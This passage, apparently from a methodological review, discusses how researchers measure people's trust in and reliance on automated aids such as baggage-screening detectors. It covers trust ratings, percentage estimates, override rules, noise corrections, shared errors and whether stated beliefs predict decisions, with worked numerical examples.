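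In these experiments, students gave their own answer for each photograph before they saw the detector's. Afterward, they chose whether to use their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had made far fewer errors, 81% chose their own answers.

Dzindolet and colleagues report the estimates and the choices separately, so we can't tell whether the students with the highest expectations were the ones who chose the detector. Students also made their estimates before they had any experience with it. But the experimenters had given them the numbers on its record before the final choice, so ignorance of that record can't explain the choice. In one of the experiments, 23% of students explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Other motives have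 nothing to do with how accurate a person thinks the detector is. Some students felt that a reward should depend on their own performance, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself also gives a feeling of control.

The form of the choice probably mattered too. In a related experiment, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They were wrong about 27% of the photographs that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, so its advice appears to have influenced them, although some photographs may have been hard for both the students and the detector. People may therefore accept advice on individual cases from an aid that they would refuse to let handle the whole task.

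### Explanations for the differences

Part of the explanation is that the measures capture different things. Trust ratings and percentage estimates correlated at 0.54 and 0.61 in the two experiments that took both, so they shared only about 30% to 37% of their variation. The rest includes opinions about aspects of the aid other than its accuracy, differences in how people use rating scales, and noise.

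Behavior also depends on self-confidence, which neither ratings nor percentage estimates of the aid measure. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, people decide whether to use an aid by comparing its perceived reliability with their own, so their opinion of the aid alone can't predict what they will do. In all three of Patton's own experiments, the difference between trust and self-confidence was related to automation use, and Biswas and colleagues' results on delegation are consistent with this explanation. In the face-matching experiment, subtracting self-confidence from ratings of the aid raised their correlation with improvement from 0.18 to 0.32, but subtracting it from percentage estimates raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.27.

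A harder task can increase people's dependence on an aid while reducing their trust in it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people who find a task difficult may depend on an aid even when they could do better alone, while the aid's errors on difficult cases reduce their trust in it. Patton found no consistent pattern in studies that varied workload. In one, a higher workload went with more trust and more compliance, but people accepted all-clears most often when the workload was low. In another, people under a higher workload looked at the automated task less and trusted the automation less, although less monitoring usually goes with more trust.

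Measurement error also lowers correlations, because random noise in one measure has no relation to random noise in the other. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' consistencies multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of first measure × consistency of second measure)

A measure's consistency is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. Psychologists call this the measure's reliability, which is unrelated to how often an aid is right. If trust ratings have a consistency of 0.8 and dependence has a consistency of 0.5, correcting for noise raises the average correlation from 0.15 to 0.15 / √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.24.

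A consistency of 0.5 is realistic for a switch rate calculated from few disagreements. Suppose people's true switch rates average 46%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each person disagrees with the aid 26 times, chance gives the observed rates a standard error of almost 10 points, so about half of their variance is noise. With 100 disagreements each, the consistency would be about 0.8.

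Even after correction, the correlation is only 0.24, so trust accounts for less than 6% of the variation in dependence. Noise alone could hide a strong correlation of 0.8 only if the product of the two consistencies were about 0.035, which would make at least one measure almost worthless.

Correlations are also lower when people differ little in what a researcher measures. If everyone uses the same aid and has seen the same record, their trust may vary much less than it would across good and bad aids. Let r be the correlation in the narrow group, and let u be how many times larger the standard deviation of trust would be in a more varied group. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter around it, the correlation in the varied group would be:

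u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r at 0.24 and u at 2, the result is about 0.44. Noise and a narrow range together could therefore make a moderate correlation appear to be only 0.15. These inputs are only illustrative, and offering a wider range of aids doesn't guarantee a wider range of trust. The performance of Holland and colleagues' system ranged from no better than guessing to perfect, but average trust in it barely changed.

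Finally, a correlation across people and an experiment that changes the aid test different things. The table shows three imaginary people who each use three aids. Each cell gives the person's trust rating out of 100, followed by their switch rate.

| Aid's reliability | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40, 50% | 55, 35% | 70, 20% |
| 80% | 50, 55% | 65, 40% | 80, 25% |
| 90% | 60, 60% | 75, 45% | 90, 30% |

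For each person, a 10-point increase in trust goes with a 5-point increase in switching. But among people using the same aid, those with higher trust switch less, with a correlation of −1. Carla may rate generously and also be the most skilled, so she is usually confident enough to keep her own answer. A researcher who tested one aid would conclude that trust reduces dependence, while one who compared the averages for the three aids would conclude that trust and dependence rise together.

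This may be why Patton found that trust and dependence consistently rose with reliability even though the average correlation between them across people was only 0.15. To separate the two kinds of relationship, researchers need to measure each person several times, with aids of different reliability, and analyze changes within each person separately from differences between people. Even then, a change in the aid may affect trust and dependence in separate ways. For example, a better aid may contradict people mainly on the answers they were least sure of.

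## Which measure can enter the override calculation

A researcher can ask whether a screener was right to override an aid given how reliable it really is, or whether the override was reasonable given how reliable she thought it was. The same override can be a mistake by the first standard and reasonable by the second, so the researcher has to choose a question before choosing a value for r in the override rule.

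Bhattacharya and colleagues build this distinction into the model behind their lie-detection experiment. A person who doesn't know the AI's accuracy compares her own chance of being right with the accuracy she expects of the AI, but her chance of earning the reward depends on the AI's actual accuracy. One group worked with an AI that was right on only 20% of transcripts, although people expected about 60%, and their final answers were 5 percentage points less accurate than their first guesses. In a group that knew the true figure, accuracy barely changed. Switching to the AI's answer was a bad policy for the first group, but it was often reasonable given what they expected.

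The two questions also lead to different remedies. A screener who overrides a good aid because she underrates it needs to learn its record. If she already knows the record and still overrides too often, hearing it again is unlikely to help.

An override can follow reasonably from an unreasonable belief about the aid's reliability. A person who thinks the aid is 75% reliable has good grounds for that belief after seeing it fail on 3 of 12 bags, but not after seeing it fail on 3 of 60. To judge the belief, a researcher has to compare it with the evidence the person saw.

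### Judging decisions by the true record

The usual measures of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. But a person can't always tell that in advance, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in a given kind of case, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.

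In the earlier example, the screener's initial answers were right on 80 of 100 bags, and the aid was right on 90. They disagreed on 26 bags, she switched on 12 of those, and her final answers were right on 88 bags. Suppose that her confidence is the only clue to which of them is right when they disagree.

| Her confidence in her first answer | Disagreements | She was right | The aid was right |
|---|---|---|---|
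| Very sure | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fairly sure | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Unsure | 12 | 1 | 11 |

Always following the aid would give 90 correct answers, which is the baseline in the framework. The ideal decision-maker would keep her answer on the 4 bags she was very sure about and switch on the other 22, for a total of 92. If it could switch only 12 times, as she did, it would switch on the 12 bags she was unsure about and get 90 right.

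The screener therefore finished four bags short of the ideal. Two of the four came from switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other two came from switching on the wrong bags, which is discrimination loss. The framework expresses each loss as a share of the gap between the baseline and the ideal, which here is also two bags.

This separation can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations hadn't improved performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. The size of the loss is uncertain because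 the main analysis gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight about each question. Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar cases together.

The framework requires the person's first answers, the AI's answers, the correct answers and the final decisions, but no measure of belief, so it can't show why the screener switched too rarely. She may have thought the aid was worse than it was, or she may have known its record and disliked giving up her own answer. To find out whether her overrides were reasonable given her belief, a researcher has to replace the aid's true reliability with a measure of how reliable she thought it was.

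### One override judged with different inputs

Suppose a screener is 70% sure that a bag contains a target, the aid gives an all-clear, and she overrides it. The aid's true reliability is 90%. Before seeing the bag, she estimated that the aid was right 75% of the time and rated her trust in it as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Under the simplest override rule, she should override only if her confidence is higher than r, the aid's reliability.

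| Input used for r | Value | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.90 | Follow |
| Percentage estimate | 0.75 | Follow |
| Trust rating, rescaled as 5/7 | 0.71 | Follow |
| Trust rating, rescaled as 4/6 | 0.67 | Override |
| Implied reliability, inferred from this override | Below 0.70 | Override |

The override was a mistake given the aid's actual reliability of 0.90, and a much smaller mistake given her own estimate of 0.75. With a reliability of 0.90, the chance that the bag contains a target after the all-clear is about 21%, so an override is wrong almost four times out of five. With a reliability of 0.75, the chance is about 44%, so overriding is only slightly worse than following the aid. Guo and colleagues measure errors by their expected loss because choosing the worse of two nearly equal options matters little.

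The screener's trust rating of 5 on the 1-to-7 scale can be converted to a percentage in several ways. Dividing 5 by 7 treats the rating as a share of the highest possible score and gives 71%. Dividing 4 by 6 treats it as a distance from the bottom of the scale, because 5 is four steps above 1 and 7 is six steps above it, and gives 67%. A researcher could also argue that an aid with two possible answers is useless at 50%, and so set 1 equal to 50% and 7 equal to 100%, which would make a rating of 5 equal to 83%. Nothing in the screener's answer favors any of these conversions, so the verdict on her override depends on the researcher's arbitrary choice.

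### Why implied reliability is circular

The last row of the table would read "override" whatever she believed. If the researcher assumes that she follows the rule, her override at a confidence of 0.70 implies that her r is below 0.70. Putting that value back into the rule will always make the override look reasonable.

Using more choices doesn't solve the problem. The screener whose crossing point was 69% appears to believe that the aid is 69% reliable, so she was apparently right to override it when her own confidence was higher than that. A colleague who starts to override at 55% would apparently be right too, because her choices would imply a reliability of 55%, even if she knew that the aid was right 90% of the time and simply disliked taking advice from a machine. *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (2022) describes the same difficulty in economics, where researchers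 who infer beliefs from actions have to assume how beliefs affect actions, which is often what they set out to measure.

The same choices can still show whether a person is consistent. The first screener went against her own threshold in 19 of 160 decisions, not counting the bags on which she was about 70% sure, which are too close to the threshold to classify. This count shows how steadily she applied her threshold, but not whether the threshold was reasonable.

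Implied reliability is more useful when a researcher estimates it from one set of choices and tests it on another. Suppose the screener's crossing point is 69% when both errors carry the same penalty, and the experimenter then makes the penalty for a miss four times the penalty for a false alarm. The screener should now override an all-clear whenever she is more than about 36% sure there is a target. If she waits until she is 55% sure, she has responded too little to the new penalties. But this test can't detect a habit that affects both sets of choices equally, such as always giving advice half the weight it deserves.

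Bets on the aid avoid that problem because they measure a user's belief separately from the override decisions being tested. Suppose her bets show that she thinks the aid is 80% reliable, but she overrides it whenever she is more than 69% sure. Her overrides when she is between 69% and 80% sure are then inconsistent with her belief.

A researcher can also estimate a person's belief from the outcomes the person has seen. Rutstrom and Wilcox did this for a repeated two-player game in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*. They used opponents' past actions to estimate players' beliefs, and these estimates could predict the players' choices better than the beliefs the players stated. For an automated aid, the researcher would feed the aid's record of successes and errors into a learning model such as the two-kernel delta rule. This isn't circular if the researcher fits the learning rates without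 using the person's overrides. But people differ in how they learn, so a model that doesn't match how the person learns would give the wrong belief.

### Testing the percentage estimate

A percentage estimate has the right unit, and a researcher can ask for it before the decision. It can therefore contradict the decision, unlike an implied reliability calculated from that decision. These are good reasons to prefer it, but it can still lead to the wrong verdict if it refers to the wrong event, if it is too noisy, or if the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

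A person can estimate an aid's accuracy correctly and still be estimating the probability of the wrong event. The simulated explosives detector in Huegli and colleagues' experiment had a hit rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and an overall accuracy of 91%. Suppose a screener correctly says that the detector is right 91% of the time, and it then gives an all-clear for a bag that she is 85% sure contains an explosive. Under the simplest rule, she should follow the detector because 0.85 is less than 0.91.

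But this detector is much better at clearing harmless bags than at finding explosives. With h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, she should override an all-clear when:

p × (1 − h) > (1 − p) × (1 − f)

The left side is 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21, and the right side is 0.15 × 0.93, or about 0.14. The chance that the bag contains an explosive is therefore about 60%, and she should override.

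The remedy is to ask about the output or situation she faces, and to use each answer in the right way.

| Question | How to use the answer |
|---|---|
| Of 100 bags with a target, on how many does the aid raise an alarm? Of 100 harmless bags, how many does it clear? | Put both into the formula with her confidence |
| Of 100 all-clears, how many are correct? | Remove the effect of the base rate, then compare with her confidence |
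| Of 100 bags that you think contain a target but the aid clears, on how many is the aid right? | Compare with 50 |

When targets are rare, rounding the answer to the question about all-clears can change the calculated reliability by several percentage points. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, 855 of 860 all-clears were correct, so the odds that an all-clear is correct are 171 to 1. Harmless bags are 19 times as common as bags with a target. Dividing 171 by 19 gives odds of 9 to 1, which corresponds to the aid's reliability of 90%. If the screener rounds 99.4% to 99%, the odds become 99 to 1, and the same calculation gives 84%, about six points lower.

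The question about disagreements needs no base rate, but one answer may cover very different cases. The aid was right in 69% of the 26 disagreements in the table. It was right on 11 of the 12 bags the screener was unsure about, but on only 1 of the 4 she was very sure about. Researchers should therefore ask separately about cases where she is sure and cases where she is unsure, though she may have seen so few of each that her answers are little more than guesses.

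Questions about closely related events can produce inconsistent answers. *Which Beliefs?* reports a daily survey of about 13,900 people in the United States between March and August 2020. People's expectations of future COVID-19 case numbers closely followed official information but were inconsistent with their estimates of the average chance of infection, although one could in principle be calculated from the other. The stated chance of infection better predicted the precautions people reported. Similarly, a person could accurately report an aid's overall record but rely on a different belief about alarms when deciding whether to accept one.

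Paying a person for accurate answers about disagreements can also distort her own first answers, because those determine which cases count as disagreements. She could change them to make her estimate easier to get right. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses this kind of distortion in economic games. Some experimenters avoid it by asking the person what the other player would do after each action she could take, whichever she chooses. With an aid, they could ask her in advance how it would respond to a bag with a target and to a harmless one.

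### How much noise changes the verdict

The screener's estimate of 75% is only five points above her confidence of 70%, so a small error in her report could change the researcher's conclusion. Suppose she believes the aid is 75% reliable, and her reports have the noise Strickland and colleagues typically found, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A single report would then fall below 70% about 36% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that her override matched her belief.

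Averaging ten independent reports reduces the noise to about 0.04, but the average would still be below 70% about 13% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 21 reports.

Independent noise is the best case. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) cites an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people distorted new reports of their beliefs toward their earlier ones. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues found that people often repeated their previous estimate exactly, and a copied number adds no information. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one report and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two reports, the standard deviation of an average of n reports is:

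σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With σ at 0.14 and ρ at 0.3, averaging ten reports reduces the noise only to about 0.085, and the average would fall on the wrong side of 70% about 28% of the time. No number of reports from her would bring the noise below about 0.077. Spacing the reports out, with other tasks in between, may make people less likely to copy their last answer.

Averaging also can't reduce the noise in her reported confidence about a particular bag, because she normally reports it only once. That noise affects the verdict, which depends on the difference between the two numbers.

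### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The simplest rule assumes that the screener's errors and the aid's are independent. Bhattacharya and colleagues' results suggest this assumption can fail. Working alone, participants were right on about 28% of transcripts in the set where the AI did worst, and on 41% and 37% in the sets where it did better. Each set had only five transcripts, so the difference could be due to chance, but a transcript that misleads an AI may well mislead people too.

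To allow for shared errors, the researcher needs to know how the aid performs on bags that look the same to her as this one. Among those bags, let a be the share of harmless bags that the aid clears, and m the share of bags with a target that it misses. She should override an all-clear when p × m > (1 − p) × a. The next table applies this rule to an aid that is 90% accurate overall, both on harmless bags and on bags with a target.

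| How the errors are related | Harmless bags like this one that the aid clears (a) | Targets in bags like this one that the aid misses (m) | Confidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Clutter that looks suspicious to her also causes false alarms | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Targets that she can see are also easy for the aid | 90% | 3% | 97% |

In the last two rows, the same bags are hard or easy for the screener and the aid. This lowers the threshold in one row and raises it in the other, so a researcher who assumes independence can't just add a standard correction.

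An estimate of the aid's overall accuracy doesn't show how often the person and the aid make the same errors. A belief about how often the aid is right when they disagree does account for shared errors, because it comes from noticing who is usually right in those cases. When the question is about the facts rather than the person's beliefs, Guo and colleagues' framework also avoids assuming that the errors are independent, by using the actual record of which cases the person and the aid each got right.

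### Reporting the range over which a verdict holds

Several of these inputs are uncertain, so a researcher should report how much each would have to change to reverse the verdict, which is called sensitivity analysis. The next table does this for the screener who was 70% sure. The starting verdict is that she should have followed the aid, and each row changes only one input.

| She should have overridden if... | Using the true reliability of 0.90 | Using her estimate of 75% |
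|---|---|---|
| the aid's reliability was below | 70% | 70% |
| her confidence was above | 90% | 75% |
| a miss was worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| the aid clears less than this share of harmless bags that look like this one | 23% | 58% |

The figures for how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm come from setting the expected losses of following and overriding equal. At a reliability of 0.90, the odds that the aid is right are 9, and her confidence of 0.70 gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Following is better unless a miss is more than 9/2.33, or about 3.9, times as bad as a false alarm. With her own estimate of the aid's reliability, the odds that it is right are only 3, so the factor is about 1.3.

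If both errors are equally bad, a fairly large mistake in any one of the other inputs would not change the verdict on the facts. The verdict on whether she acted reasonably is much less certain. Even an average of ten independent reports leaves a range of roughly 66% to 84% for her belief, which includes 70%. By her own estimate, she would also have been right to override if she thought a miss was just one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Most screeners at a real checkpoint probably think a miss is far worse than that, and with that weighting the verdict on the facts could change too.

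### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

A more fundamental objection is that people may not base their decisions on the beliefs they report. The best-known evidence comes from *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008). Participants played 14 two-player games in which each player chose one of three actions and the payoffs depended on both choices. They also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. A best response is the action with the highest average payoff if those stated beliefs are right.

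On average, participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Choosing at random would give a best response about a third of the time, so the beliefs had some connection to the choices, but the match was poor. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for random mistakes in choosing, and they still rejected the hypothesis that one set of beliefs lay behind both the statements and the actions. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions did. People may have considered their opponent's reasoning more carefully when a question directed their attention to it.

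Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found better agreement. In ten games that also had three actions per player, 67.2% of actions were best responses to stated beliefs. The difference may be partly because these games were simpler. That would be encouraging for research on aids, because an override involves only two options and doesn't require the person to work out what an opponent is thinking.

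People's decisions can also depend on information their stated beliefs leave out. In *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?*, Liu and Palmer (2021) compared people's forecasts of house prices with their decisions about investing in property. People's beliefs about past returns predicted their decisions even after the researchers accounted for their forecasts, and many said they relied more on past returns than on their reported expectations. A screener could likewise say the aid will be right 85% of the time and still override it because she remembers its last mistake. However, Liu and Palmer also list studies in which stated expectations did predict investment.

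Across many subjects, the relationship between beliefs and behavior is usually weak. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) puts the typical correlation below 0.2. It proposes that people are more likely to act on a belief when it is closer to the behavior. If so, a screener's belief about what happens when the aid contradicts her should predict her overrides better than her general belief about the aid's accuracy.

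A strong relationship wouldn't settle the matter either, because people may adjust their stated beliefs to fit what they have done. In a group coordination experiment at Xiamen University (*One Step at a Time*, 2020), people's contributions closely followed their stated beliefs about what the others would do, but the researchers couldn't rule out that people had stated those beliefs to justify their decisions. Andreoni and Sanchez, in *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?*, found direct evidence that people do this. Participants played a game in which they could act selfishly, stated what they believed about their opponent, and then did a separate task designed to reveal their true beliefs. Some who had acted selfishly misstated their beliefs to make themselves look better. A screener who wrongly overrode an aid has a similar reason to claim afterward that she had thought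 it was unreliable.

Asking before the decision removes that motive, though it may influence the decision. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects of this kind. Rutstrom and Wilcox found that asking about beliefs changed how people played, but only in early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs.

These findings weaken the case for percentage estimates but don't provide a better general substitute. So when an estimate doesn't match an override, either the person decided badly given her belief, or the number she reported was not the belief she used. A bet on the aid can help show which. Suppose the screener who said 75% and overrode at 70% doesn't mind unknown odds, and prefers a lottery with a 68% chance of winning to a bet on the aid. She probably thinks the aid is less than 68% reliable, which fits the override. If her bets also put the aid at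 75%, her estimate was probably sincere, and the researcher should look for another reason for the override, such as a greater fear of missing a target.
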